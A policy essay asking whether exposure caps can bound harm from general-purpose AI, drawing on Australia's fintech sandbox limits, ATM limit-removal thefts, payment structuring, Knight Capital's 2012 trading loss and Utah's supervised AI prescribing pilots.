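# Can exposure caps bound harm from general-purpose AI the way transaction limits bound fintech risk?

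## What a transaction limit bounds in Australia's fintech sandbox

An exposure cap is a limit that a regulator or company sets on how much people may use a product, to limit the harm it can do. Financial regulators have used such caps for about a decade when they let young firms try out new products on real customers. If a firm may take in only A$5 million during its trial, its customers can lose at most A$5 million, and everyone knows this before the trial starts. AI companies also limit the use of their models, and it would be very useful if those limits gave the same assurance. It is unclear whether they can do so for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for.

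Limits on AI models fall into four kinds. User limits restrict who or how many people may use a model, and query limits restrict how often they may use it. Domain limits rule out certain subjects, and autonomy limits restrict what the model may do without a person's approval. Finance has a rough counterpart for each. A regulator can cap the number of clients, cap the money they put in, list the products a firm may offer, or require a qualified adviser to check a computer's advice before the client acts on it. To judge the comparison, we need to know what the financial limits achieve and why they work. Australia is a good place to start because its government wrote simple numbers into law.

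### The Australian rules

A firm that wants to sell investments, insurance or financial advice normally needs a licence first, and getting one takes time and money that a start-up may not have. A regulatory sandbox temporarily relaxes some rules so that the firm can test its product on a small scale. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox for financial technology, or fintech, in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Hilary Allen, 2025) cites counts showing that more than 50 countries have followed Britain and that there were about 100 sandboxes of all kinds by 2023. Some of these are for AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to run an AI sandbox or join one.

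In *A Better Model for Australia's Enhanced FinTech Sandbox*, Didenko (2021) complains that regulators can call almost anything a "sandbox". The paper's proposed working definition is a long-term scheme in which firms test on the open market with real customers, under a regulator's supervision and with limited exceptions from the ordinary rules.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has run Australia's present scheme, the "enhanced regulatory sandbox", since it opened on 1 September 2020. To enter, a firm sends ASIC a notice describing its service and explaining why the service is new and why its benefits to the public will outweigh its harms. ASIC then has 30 days to refuse. If it doesn't, the firm may start on day 31.

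The Australian Government's *Corporations (FinTech Sandbox Australian Financial Services Licence Exemption) Regulations 2020* set the limits. Under section 12, each retail client, roughly an ordinary member of the public, can commit no more than A$10,000 in total to certain products as a result of the firm's services. Section 13 sets a maximum of A$5 million for all clients together. Each test may last 24 months, and the firm cannot extend, pause or restart that period. A firm that adds a second product after six months gets a new 24 months for it, but the A$5 million limit stays the same and covers everything the firm and its related companies have ever done in the sandbox.

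The sandbox does not limit the number of clients. It also sets no individual limit for wholesale clients, who are mostly businesses and wealthy investors, according to a summary by the law firm McCullough Robertson. One wholesale client could therefore take up the whole A$5 million.

The firm must also have a way to compensate people. It has to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, and it ordinarily has to hold professional indemnity insurance, which pays out when a firm's misconduct or mistakes cost its clients money. According to ASIC's guidance for applicants, *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, an adequate policy covers at least A$1 million for any one claim and for all claims combined. The firm must keep both its membership and its insurance for 12 months after the test ends.

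The compulsory insurance may cover as little as a fifth of the money at stake, and it pays only for losses resulting from a breach of the law or of the sandbox's conditions. A client whose shares simply fall in value gets nothing from it. Only the A$5 million cap limits the total at stake.

### From the limit to a maximum loss

The arithmetic is short. Number the clients from 1 to n. Let cᵢ be the most that client i can lose, lᵢ what that client in fact loses, L the total loss and C the overall cap. Then

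L = l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ C

If the cap C is A$5 million and every retail client is at the A$10,000 limit, 500 clients exhaust the cap. If each client puts in A$1,000 instead, the firm can serve 5,000 clients, and the most they can lose together is still A$5 million.

This bound holds without any estimate of probability, even if the product is very bad and all 500 clients lose everything on the same afternoon for the same reason. Most other methods of managing risk require some idea of how likely losses are and whether they tend to occur together, which a regulator does not know about a new product.

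But the chain of inequalities holds only if four conditions are met. These are easy to overlook in finance because money so often meets them by default.

Each counted unit must have a maximum loss. This is the step from lᵢ to cᵢ. A share bought outright can't fall below zero, so the A$10,000 that a client commits measures both use and the worst outcome. The drafters protected this property by excluding derivatives and margin loans, which can lose a client more than the original stake. Section 10 bars them for wholesale clients, and the list of products for retail clients omits them. A firm that runs a crowd-funding service may offer only fully paid shares, so that no company can later ask the holder for the rest of the price. A query to an AI model is also a unit of use, but it has no such maximum attached. Most queries can do no harm, and it is hard to say in advance what the worst one could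 do.

The equality at the start of the chain requires the total loss to be the sum of the losses from each unit. It fails if some of the harm falls on people who aren't clients, or if the units together do damage that no unit does alone. For example, if a client passes the firm's stock tip to a brother who then loses his savings on it, the sum leaves out the brother's loss. This probably matters little for a firm with A$5 million of business, which is too small to move a market or start a bank run.

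For a cap to hold, a firm has to know which dollars belong to which client, and the regulator has to know which firms are related. Otherwise, one company could split itself into ten and take in A$50 million. The regulations prevent this by making related companies share a single cap and letting only one of them test at a time. They deliberately leave other gaps open. The A$10,000 limit applies per client and per provider, so someone who signs up with three sandbox firms can commit A$30,000. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2020) to the regulations also states that commitments a client makes outside the firm's advice do not count. A client might invest A$10,000 in a fund on the firm's advice, like the result, and then invest another A$40,000 in the same fund independently. The firm would not have broken any limit, although its advice contributed to the whole A$50,000 investment.

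The last condition is that somebody can stop the use before more harm follows. A firm that breaks one of the exposure limits loses its exemption automatically, and ASIC can also cancel an exemption by written notice if clients have suffered significant harm. But ASIC expects firms to monitor their own limits, so a firm that counts carelessly could pass A$5 million before anyone outside noticed. It would then be trading without a licence, which gives firms a reason to count carefully. Money also leaves records that an investigator can add up afterwards.

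Another reason stopping works well for investments is that the total possible loss cannot grow afterward. When the exemption ends, clients still hold what they bought, and its value may keep falling, but the total already includes all of that loss, and no new money comes in.

### A ceiling and a lower expected loss

If all four conditions hold, a cap sets a ceiling that total harm cannot exceed. If they do not, the cap may still lower the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. People easily confuse these two claims because, in the simple financial case, a tighter cap lowers both the ceiling and the expected loss. For example, if each of the firm's 500 clients has A$10,000 at stake and a 2% chance of losing it all, the expected loss is A$100,000 and the ceiling is A$5 million. Halving the number of clients halves both figures.

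Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model answers 10,000 queries a day and that one answer in a million helps somebody do A$1 billion of damage. The expected loss is A$10 million a day. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would reduce this to A$1 million, which is a worthwhile improvement. The limit makes a disaster less likely, but the worst case on any given day is still at least A$1 billion, because a single bad answer is enough to cause it.

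With a ceiling, a regulator can promise a maximum loss even if it is completely wrong about how risky the product is. If the regulator only lowers the expected loss, any promise it makes depends on the estimate of one in a million, which may be poor for a new AI model.

### Insurance

The first condition runs into problems even within finance. Firms may test insurance products in the Australian sandbox, but section 12(2) of the regulations exempts general insurance and life risk insurance from the A$10,000 limit. Section 13(1) includes them in the A$5 million limit, but measures them by "gross written premiums", which are the amounts clients agree to pay for their policies. The amounts the policies would pay out are not counted.

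A firm that sells home insurance at A$1,000 a year for houses worth A$600,000 (made-up but ordinary figures) can sell 5,000 policies before it reaches the A$5 million cap. Those policies cover A$3 billion of property, 600 times the cap. If a client's house burns down and the claim goes unpaid, the client loses A$600,000, but the firm has counted only the A$1,000 premium toward the cap.

The claim might go unpaid if the insurer fails. The regulations guard against that by requiring a retail client's policy to come from an insurer that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has authorised. APRA makes insurers hold capital against the claims they may face. It also supervises the institutions that back the other products outside the A$10,000 limit, which are life insurance, pension products, bank deposits and bank payment services. The government seems to have left out the individual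 limit where it could rely on another regulator's rules. In these cases the insurer's capital limits the loss, and the premium count mostly restricts how much business the firm can do.

The sandbox firm's own mistakes are the greater worry. It might sell the wrong cover, or describe the cover wrongly, so that a solvent insurer has good grounds to refuse the claim. If a badly written online form leaves flood cover out of every policy, and a river then floods 50 of the insured houses beyond repair, the clients lose A$30 million. The premiums on those 50 policies came to A$50,000. The firm's compulsory indemnity cover, at the A$1 million minimum, would not pay for two of the houses. Whether losses occurred together made no difference while each client's loss had a maximum, but without that maximum, one shared error can take the total far above C.

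According to Insurance News, an insurance industry submission to a recent government review of the sandbox called the A$10,000 cap a serious obstacle to testing insurance, where premiums are often low but "risk exposure is high and can be long-tailed", meaning that claims may arrive years later. The complaint about the cap looks mistaken, because section 12(2) exempts from it the kinds of insurance that a sandbox firm may sell, but the description of insurance is right. The long tail is also a problem for the fourth condition, because ending the firm's exemption stops new sales while policies already sold go on producing claims, possibly after the 12 months of compulsory compensation cover have run out.

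Lending is a milder example. Firms may test consumer loans of more than A$2,000 and less than A$25,000, and each loan counts toward the cap at its value. The borrower receives that money, so the loan's value does not measure what they could lose. The harm comes from interest, fees and the consequences of default, which could be much less than the loan or, in a bad case, more. Other laws on responsible lending and fees still apply and probably keep the harm modest in most cases, but the count measures the amount of business done, which is a proxy for harm and does not bound it.

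So the A$5 million limit caps losses on shares and similar investments that clients buy outright, at least for the commitments that count toward it. For insurance, it caps only the premiums. The headline figure doesn't show this difference, and any AI limit whose unit is easy to count can mislead in the same way.

### How Britain does it

Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the British regulator sets a strict limit on the size of each test, case by case, rather than a single figure like A$5 million. The firm's testing plan has to state its customer or transaction limit, its safeguards and how it will close the test down. The suggested length is three to six months, at most a quarter of Australia's maximum. Retail customers should not bear the risks of the test. They keep the right to complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and to use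 the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims.

A promise of compensation differs from the Australian promise. Compensation moves a loss from the customer to the firm, an insurer or the other firms that fund the scheme, without changing the total loss. It may still be more valuable to the customer. It works because the loss is financial, so money can replace what was lost.

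The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the first year of tests, including how officials handled cases that a plain cap would miss. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the funds went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value without interest. A dozen such promises on ordinary houses would total millions of pounds, whatever the firm charged, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover its outstanding promises. Some start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance themselves but often could not meet the capital rules, even for a small test. They could instead sell policies on behalf of an established insurer, which is much the same arrangement as in Australia.

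Tests of automated financial advice had an early version of an autonomy limit, because in most of them qualified advisers checked what the software produced. In one test, an adviser sat with the client and could correct the recommendation before the client received it. In another, the software sent its report straight to the client, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. The second design is clever because it lets the firm test the whole automatic process while a person still checks the advice before the client acts on it, but it depends on the client obeying the warning.

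All of this takes staff, since each British firm has its own case officer, who helps to design the test. ASIC relies on what the firm writes in its notice and does not ordinarily ask for more. The first Australian sandbox, from 2016, involved even less oversight, with no vetting at entry, and a consumer group called the proposal a "regulatory holiday". Didenko argues that Australia should move to the usual model, in which the regulator examines and approves each firm. When fewer people examine each product, consumer protection depends more on the transaction limit, so it matters more whether that limit measures harm.

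### The evidence on sandboxes

No study seems to measure how much harm the caps have prevented. Allen, a law professor at American University and a long-standing critic of sandboxes, reviewed ten years of experience with them and found that the empirical work covers how well participating firms attract funding and how many patents they obtain. She found "scant—if any" hard evidence on whether the public is better off.

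The best work on the other side comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. As Allen reports it, they studied British sandbox firms' access to capital, survival and patenting, and concluded that the sandbox helps young fintech firms raise money and innovate. They think this is partly because it reduces investors' uncertainty, but they do not rule out that admission simply works as a stamp of approval. They also warn that their results do not show sandboxes to be good for welfare overall, since consumer protection and financial stability matter too. They disagree with Allen less than it might seem, because they studied the effects on firms, while Allen's complaint is that hardly anyone has studied the effects on customers.

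The FCA's own assessment reports that it accepted 50 of the 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and that 41 of those had tested or were testing by October 2017. At least 40% of the firms that finished testing in the first round received investment during or after their tests. On consumer protection, the FCA reports that every test kept to the standard safeguards and that one firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up. These findings describe compliance and don't show what would have happened to customers without the limits.

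Australia may have some of the data needed for a better answer. ASIC asks each firm for a short report after its test, with the number of clients and the number and nature of complaints, but it does not require the report or normally publish the details. The first sandbox attracted seven firms in almost four years, and the present one had accepted only 19 by the time of the recent review, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Enhanced regulatory sandbox under review*. Even if all 19 had reached their A$5 million limits, the total would be A$95 million. With so few firms, and no comparable group trading without caps, it would be hard to detect any effect of the caps statistically.

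This gap doesn't matter very much for the ceiling itself, because clients who buy A$5 million of shares outright cannot, as a matter of arithmetic, lose more than A$5 million on them. The evidence would matter for judging whether theSandbox caps' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and for products such as insurance, where the arithmetic does not hold. Allen also cites work by Doug Sarro, another law professor, on Canadian regulators that admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to their sandboxes. Sarro found that they tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered serious harm. If that is typical, a regulator may well choose a sensible unit for capping familiar dangers but a poor one for new dangers.

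Australia may soon replace its sandbox's fixed limits. Firms find them too rigid, and the law firm Piper Alderman argued in its submission to the sandbox review that fixed exposure caps discourage firms from taking part. In September 2026, the government agreed to repeal the legislation and let ASIC design a more flexible sandbox under its existing powers (Australian Treasury, *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox*, 2026). It gave no figures for the new limits and no date for the repeal.

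## How limits have failed in finance

The A$5 million calculation assumes that the firm will stop at that limit. This is a fairly safe assumption in the Australian sandbox, because a small firm with a few hundred clients has time to add up their money. But card companies and stockbrokers apply their limits by computer, often many times a second, and some of those limits have failed badly.

### The prepaid-card thefts

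A prepaid debit card looks like an ideal exposure cap because the holder can spend only the sum loaded onto it. Some employers pay wages this way, and charities use the cards to distribute disaster relief. Limits on cash withdrawals should also restrict how much a thief can take with a stolen card.

In December 2012 and February 2013, thieves used 17 prepaid accounts to take about $45 million from cash machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*, hackers broke into the networks of companies that process card payments for banks over several months. They raised the balances on a few accounts and removed the withdrawal limits. They then sent the card details to crews in 26 countries, who went from machine to machine withdrawing cash.

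The first theft hit the National Bank of Ras Al-Khaimah (RAKBANK) in the United Arab Emirates, and the second hit the Bank of Muscat in Oman. TechCentral.ie's *Payment card processors hacked in $45m fraud* and The Christian Science Monitor's *How do you get $45 million from ATMs?* both cite the indictment for the number of accounts, so we can calculate the loss per account.

| | RAKBANK, December 2012 | Bank of Muscat, February 2013 |
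| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 5 | 12 |
| Withdrawals | about 4,500 | about 36,000 |
| Total loss | $5 million | $40 million |
| Loss per account | $1 million | $3.3 million |
| Average withdrawal | about $1,100 | about $1,100 |

The losses were uneven. According to TechCentral.ie, a single card number accounted for $2.4 million in New York, taken in 2,904 withdrawals, and another $6.5 million elsewhere. If each of the 12 Muscat accounts had kept a hypothetical limit of $1,000 a day, the thieves could have taken at most $24,000 over two days, since the withdrawals continued past midnight. They took more than 1,600 times that amount.

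The average withdrawal was fairly modest, but the limits that should have stopped repeated withdrawals were gone, so the total depended on how many people were at the machines and how soon somebody shut the accounts down. In the February theft, the crews averaged about one withdrawal a second for ten hours. Even so, the processors' systems could still record each withdrawal against the right account, and the hackers stayed inside the networks to watch. The Christian Science Monitor reports that they used the running totals to check what the crews owed them.

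So a limit is only as secure as the system that stores it. Once the intruders were inside the processor, they could change both the balance and the withdrawal limit, so the two were not independent protections. They would have needed a second break-in to remove a separate limit in the bank's own systems, such as a maximum daily payout on all its prepaid cards. The limits on an AI account are also stored in a company's computers, so they have the same weakness.

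Similar thefts happened before and after these. In 2008, intruders at RBS WorldPay, a payments company, raised daily withdrawal limits and stole $9 million (Trade Arabia, *Prepaid debit cards*). Ercan Findikoglu, who organised the 2012 and 2013 thefts, had already taken about $10 million by the same method in 2011. He pleaded guilty and received eight years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years*. Krebs on Security (2018) described gangs still removing limits on withdrawal amounts and the number of daily transactions just before they sent people to cash machines.

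Card limits probably still prevent a good deal of ordinary theft, since a thief with one stolen card can't rewrite a processor's database. They lower the expected loss, but the bank's worst case depended on the security of another company's network.

### Splitting payments to stay under a threshold

Dividing up the activity that a limit counts makes the limit much easier to get around. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. This is a reporting threshold rather than a cap, because a customer may deposit $1 million in cash and accept the report. Customers who want to avoid a report treat the threshold as a cap and split their cash into smaller transactions, which is known as structuring.

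The FDIC's *Appendix A to Part 103* (1988), which reprints a government ruling, describes a teller who notices that the same person comes in every day and buys between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's cheques with cash. Over a five-day week, this person could convert up to $49,500 in cash without a single transaction passing $10,000.

The first legal remedy is to add up linked transactions. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. All the bank's domestic branches count together, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day. To add transactions up, the bank has to know who its customers are. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, explains that a bank's report of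 the transactions must include the specific information used to identify the customer, such as a driver's licence number, and not just the words "known customer".

The person in the 1988 example would get past this rule because each day's total is under $10,000. So would somebody who used ten banks on the same day, since each bank knows only about its own share. Congress dealt with such cases by making structuring itself a crime. The definition that the FFIEC quotes covers transactions "at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", if the purpose is to evade the report. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists penalties of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

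The criminal law therefore covers more than any single bank can count. A prosecutor can add up records from ten banks months later, which may deter people but does not stop the money on the day. This is enough for a reporting rule, which exists to help investigators. A cap meant to prevent harm can work only if the total is known while the transactions are still happening.

Lowering the threshold makes splitting transactions more work. In September 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ordered money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more and verify the identity of whoever makes them. Moving $50,000 unreported takes five transactions under the ordinary threshold but at least 51 under the new one. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) also encourages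 businesses to report customers who seem to be evading the threshold, so FinCEN evidently expects people to try. The order lasts until March 2027.

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering the opposite change, raising the national thresholds to reduce the burden on community banks. It may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, which makes sense if identity matters more than the dollar amount. The 1988 example suggests that it often does.

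People have used many accounts to get past AI query limits in much the same way. To add up usage across linked accounts, an AI company needs to know who is behind them. Even then, it would not see what a person does with other companies' models.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, although nobody had broken in or split up transactions to stay under a limit. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

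Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician missed one of the program's eight servers when installing new code. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares bought for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. On 1 August, the new orders happened to switch it back on.

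A customer's order is a small exposure cap, since the broker must stop after buying, say, 500 shares. Without the counter, the server kept trading after orders were filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

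The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, already required a second safeguard. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also be reasonably designed to catch erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of the wrong size, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

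Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could automatically block orders. It did have a $2 million position limit on the "33 Account", where the unwanted trades were accumulating. This account held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfinished order. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, so orders continued after the account passed $2 million. By the end, the firm's unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

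The limit depended on a person noticing when it was exceeded, and Knight's monitoring tool made this difficult. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Before the opening, an internal system had sent 97 emails about an error that named the old function, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those as well.

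The cost of relying on people can be put in a formula. Let C be the loss at which a limit should take effect, r the fastest rate at which losses can grow, and t the time it takes to stop after that. Then

maximum loss = C + r × t

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, a person who needed ten minutes to understand the problem would have let losses run $100 million past any cap, while an automatic block would have stopped them almost immediately. A sandbox firm that takes in a few thousand dollars a day can check its total once a week without going far over its cap. If the rate is unknown, as it may be for a new product, only a very short delay will keep losses near the cap.

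Even an automatic block on positions would not have put a strict ceiling on Knight's losses, because the price of a share sold short can rise without limit before the firm buys it back. But Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, a block at $50 million would have kept the loss to around $3.5 million, which a broker of its size could have absorbed.

Knight's $460 million loss also doesn't include the effects on other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Some traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

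The market access rule had begun to apply in July 2011, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). A regulator that requires caps on AI systems would face the same difficulty, since a company can sincerely report that it has a limit when the limit is displayed on a screen but not enforced.

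### What an insurance limit bounds

Insurers covered nearly all of the Bank of Muscat's loss from the theft. The bank set aside $39 million for it in early 2013, and its insurers later agreed to pay $38.8 million, according to FinTech Futures' *Bank Muscat Insurance Covers Nearly $40 Million in Global ATM Heist* (2013). The bank had already said that no customers lost money, as Finextra's *Bank Muscat hit by $39m pre-paid card fraud* reported.

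Insurance policies usually have a limit too, but the insurer pays for damage only up to that limit, and the damage itself can be larger. If a firm with a $10 million policy causes $200 million of damage, the insurer pays $10 million (ignoring any excess). The firm owes the other $190 million, and if it goes bankrupt, the people it hurt bear whatever it can't pay.

A policy limit works well as an exposure cap for the insurer. Every policy has a maximum payout and a named customer, so the insurer's total exposure can't exceed the sum of the limits. But no insurer keeps that much money on hand. It relies on most customers not claiming in the same year, an assumption that AI could undermine.

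Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer sells 10,000 policies with limits of $5 million each, and that each has a 0.1% chance of a full claim in any year. The limits add up to $50 billion, but the insurer expects only ten claims a year, costing $50 million. If the claims are independent, there will almost never be more than 25 in a year, so $125 million will almost always cover them.

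If all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the 0.1% is the chance of a fault that affects every one of them, the expected cost is still $50 million a year and the limits still add up to $50 billion. But in the year of the fault, all 10,000 claims arrive together. An insurer with $125 million can then pay only 0.25% of what it owes, so most victims get nothing even though no claim exceeds its limit. The card thefts were a small version of this shared failure, since one break-in at a processor removed the limits on 12 accounts at once.

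An insurer that worries about such a fault can lower its limits, cap the number of customers it covers that depend on the same model, or exclude losses caused by AI. An exclusion cuts the insurer's exposure to zero but leaves the loss with the firm that used the model, or with the people that firm has harmed. Firms that have to pay for AI's mistakes themselves may use it more carefully, but a firm can pay only as much as it owns.

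## Automated prescribing in Utah

The nearest AI equivalent of a fintech sandbox is in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024, can waive particular rules for a company testing an AI product if the industry's regulator also signs the agreement. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to people who have not seen a doctor.

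Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. The AI analyses the photos and chooses a treatment. Patients then check in every week. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working.

### What Nolla's AI may do

The AI may treat only mild to moderate acne, and only with a few topical medicines, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin (often sold as Accutane), a pill that works well against severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fixed rules in the software block certain patients or refer them to a physician, including those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

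Supervision loosens in stages. At first, two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Nolla can then apply for weekly reviews of prescriptions the AI has already issued. To qualify, the AI must have agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never missed a case that the fixed rules should have stopped. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported adverse event.

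Accounts of the patient numbers differ slightly. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says the stages change at the 100th and 500th patients and describes the last stage as a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 patients after the first 100. The state also wants 95% agreement over "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

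If a patient has a severe adverse event, or if there is a data breach or critical system failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to needing a physician's approval. The office can end the trial at any time for any reason. In ordinary months, Nolla sends the state a safety summary, and outside auditors examine records of the AI's decisions with the patients' names removed.

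The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm that the AI's outputs cause, and injured patients can still sue. The company must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's mistakes, or show that it can pay for them itself. Like the Australian insurance requirement, these terms compensate patients without limiting the harm.

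The state's description of the trial includes no maximum number of patients. Supervision loosens at the 100th and 500th patients, which limits how many people the AI can treat at each stricter level. After the 500th, the number can keep growing until the 12-month trial ends.

### The earlier trial with renewals

Utah's first prescribing trial gave the AI a simpler job, renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI is run by Doctronic, a New York start-up. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and each renewal lasts at most 90 days. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the trial started in December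 2025 with 190 drugs.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | about 190 at the start | a few, all for use on the skin |
| A physician approves each prescription first | first 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | first 100 patients, with two physicians |
| A physician reviews each prescription afterwards | next 1,000 patients | until about the 500th or 600th patient |
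| Final stage | 5–10% of renewals each month | at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Doctronic's patients must prove their identity through an outside company and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The identity check is meant to stop people from collecting extra refills through several accounts, much as American banks try to catch customers who split up their cash transactions. Doctronic has an advantage over the banks because it also looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records, where it can find newer prescriptions from elsewhere. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a physician. The pharmacists' check happens outside the company's computers, unlike the limits that the prepaid-card thieves removed.

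In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension, because they feared that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer about the trial as it stood in April, but the board's worry applies mostly to the later stages, when physicians no longer approve each renewal first.

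The office has since changed the agreement in ways that suggest the critics had a point. The AI used to move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. This makes sense, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills reveal little about how the AI handles antidepressants. The office also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

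The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set a pass mark. In a later trial with psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires another company, Legion Health, to reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

It is still hard to tell how well any of this works. The office's FAQ describes the companies' monthly reports in some detail but gives no results from them. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy.

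### Why the drug list makes the patient count meaningful

Let N be the number of patients and H the most harm that any permitted treatment can do to one of them. Then

total harm ≤ N × H

The calculation is the same as for the Australian sandbox, with H replacing the A$10,000 that each client could commit. Australian law sets that figure directly, whereas in Utah H comes from the list of drugs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of the AI's acne prescriptions are wrong and that the worst reaction to any cream on the list costs $2,000 in treatment and lost work. Among 500 patients, we would expect 20 wrong prescriptions, which could cost up to $40,000. If the true error rate is 40%, that figure rises to $400,000. Even if every prescription is wrong and every patient has the worst reaction, the total is $1 million.

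Now suppose the state adds isotretinoin to the list, and a child born with severe defects needs $5 million of care over a lifetime. The ceiling for the same 500 patients rises to $2.5 billion. Adding one drug has multiplied the ceiling by 2,500, while halving the number of patients would only halve it, so restricting the list lowers the ceiling far more than restricting the number of patients. The most dangerous drug on the list determines H, however rarely the AI prescribes it. A count of patients would also miss the person with the largest loss, because the injured child would not be one of the patients.

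For the same reason, Doctronic's trial has a higher ceiling on harm per patient than Nolla's, although renewing a prescription sounds more routine than writing one. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause fatal bleeding. A bad renewal could therefore kill a patient, though this is unlikely because a physician has already judged that the patient should take the drug.

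H is also less certain than a sum of money, because our belief that acne creams do limited harm comes from long experience with them rather than from arithmetic. A patient could have an extreme allergic reaction, or the AI could mistake another disease for acne and delay its treatment. The list still guarantees that one bad decision affects roughly one patient, so 500 bad decisions harm about 500 people.

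The other three conditions for a ceiling hold fairly well. Total harm is close to the sum of harm to individual patients, because one person's rash doesn't make another's worse. Clindamycin is a small exception, because using an antibiotic can encourage resistant bacteria that spread to others. Counting is easy because each prescription carries a name, although someone could share a cream with a younger brother. The rule about pregnancy presumably depends on what patients report.

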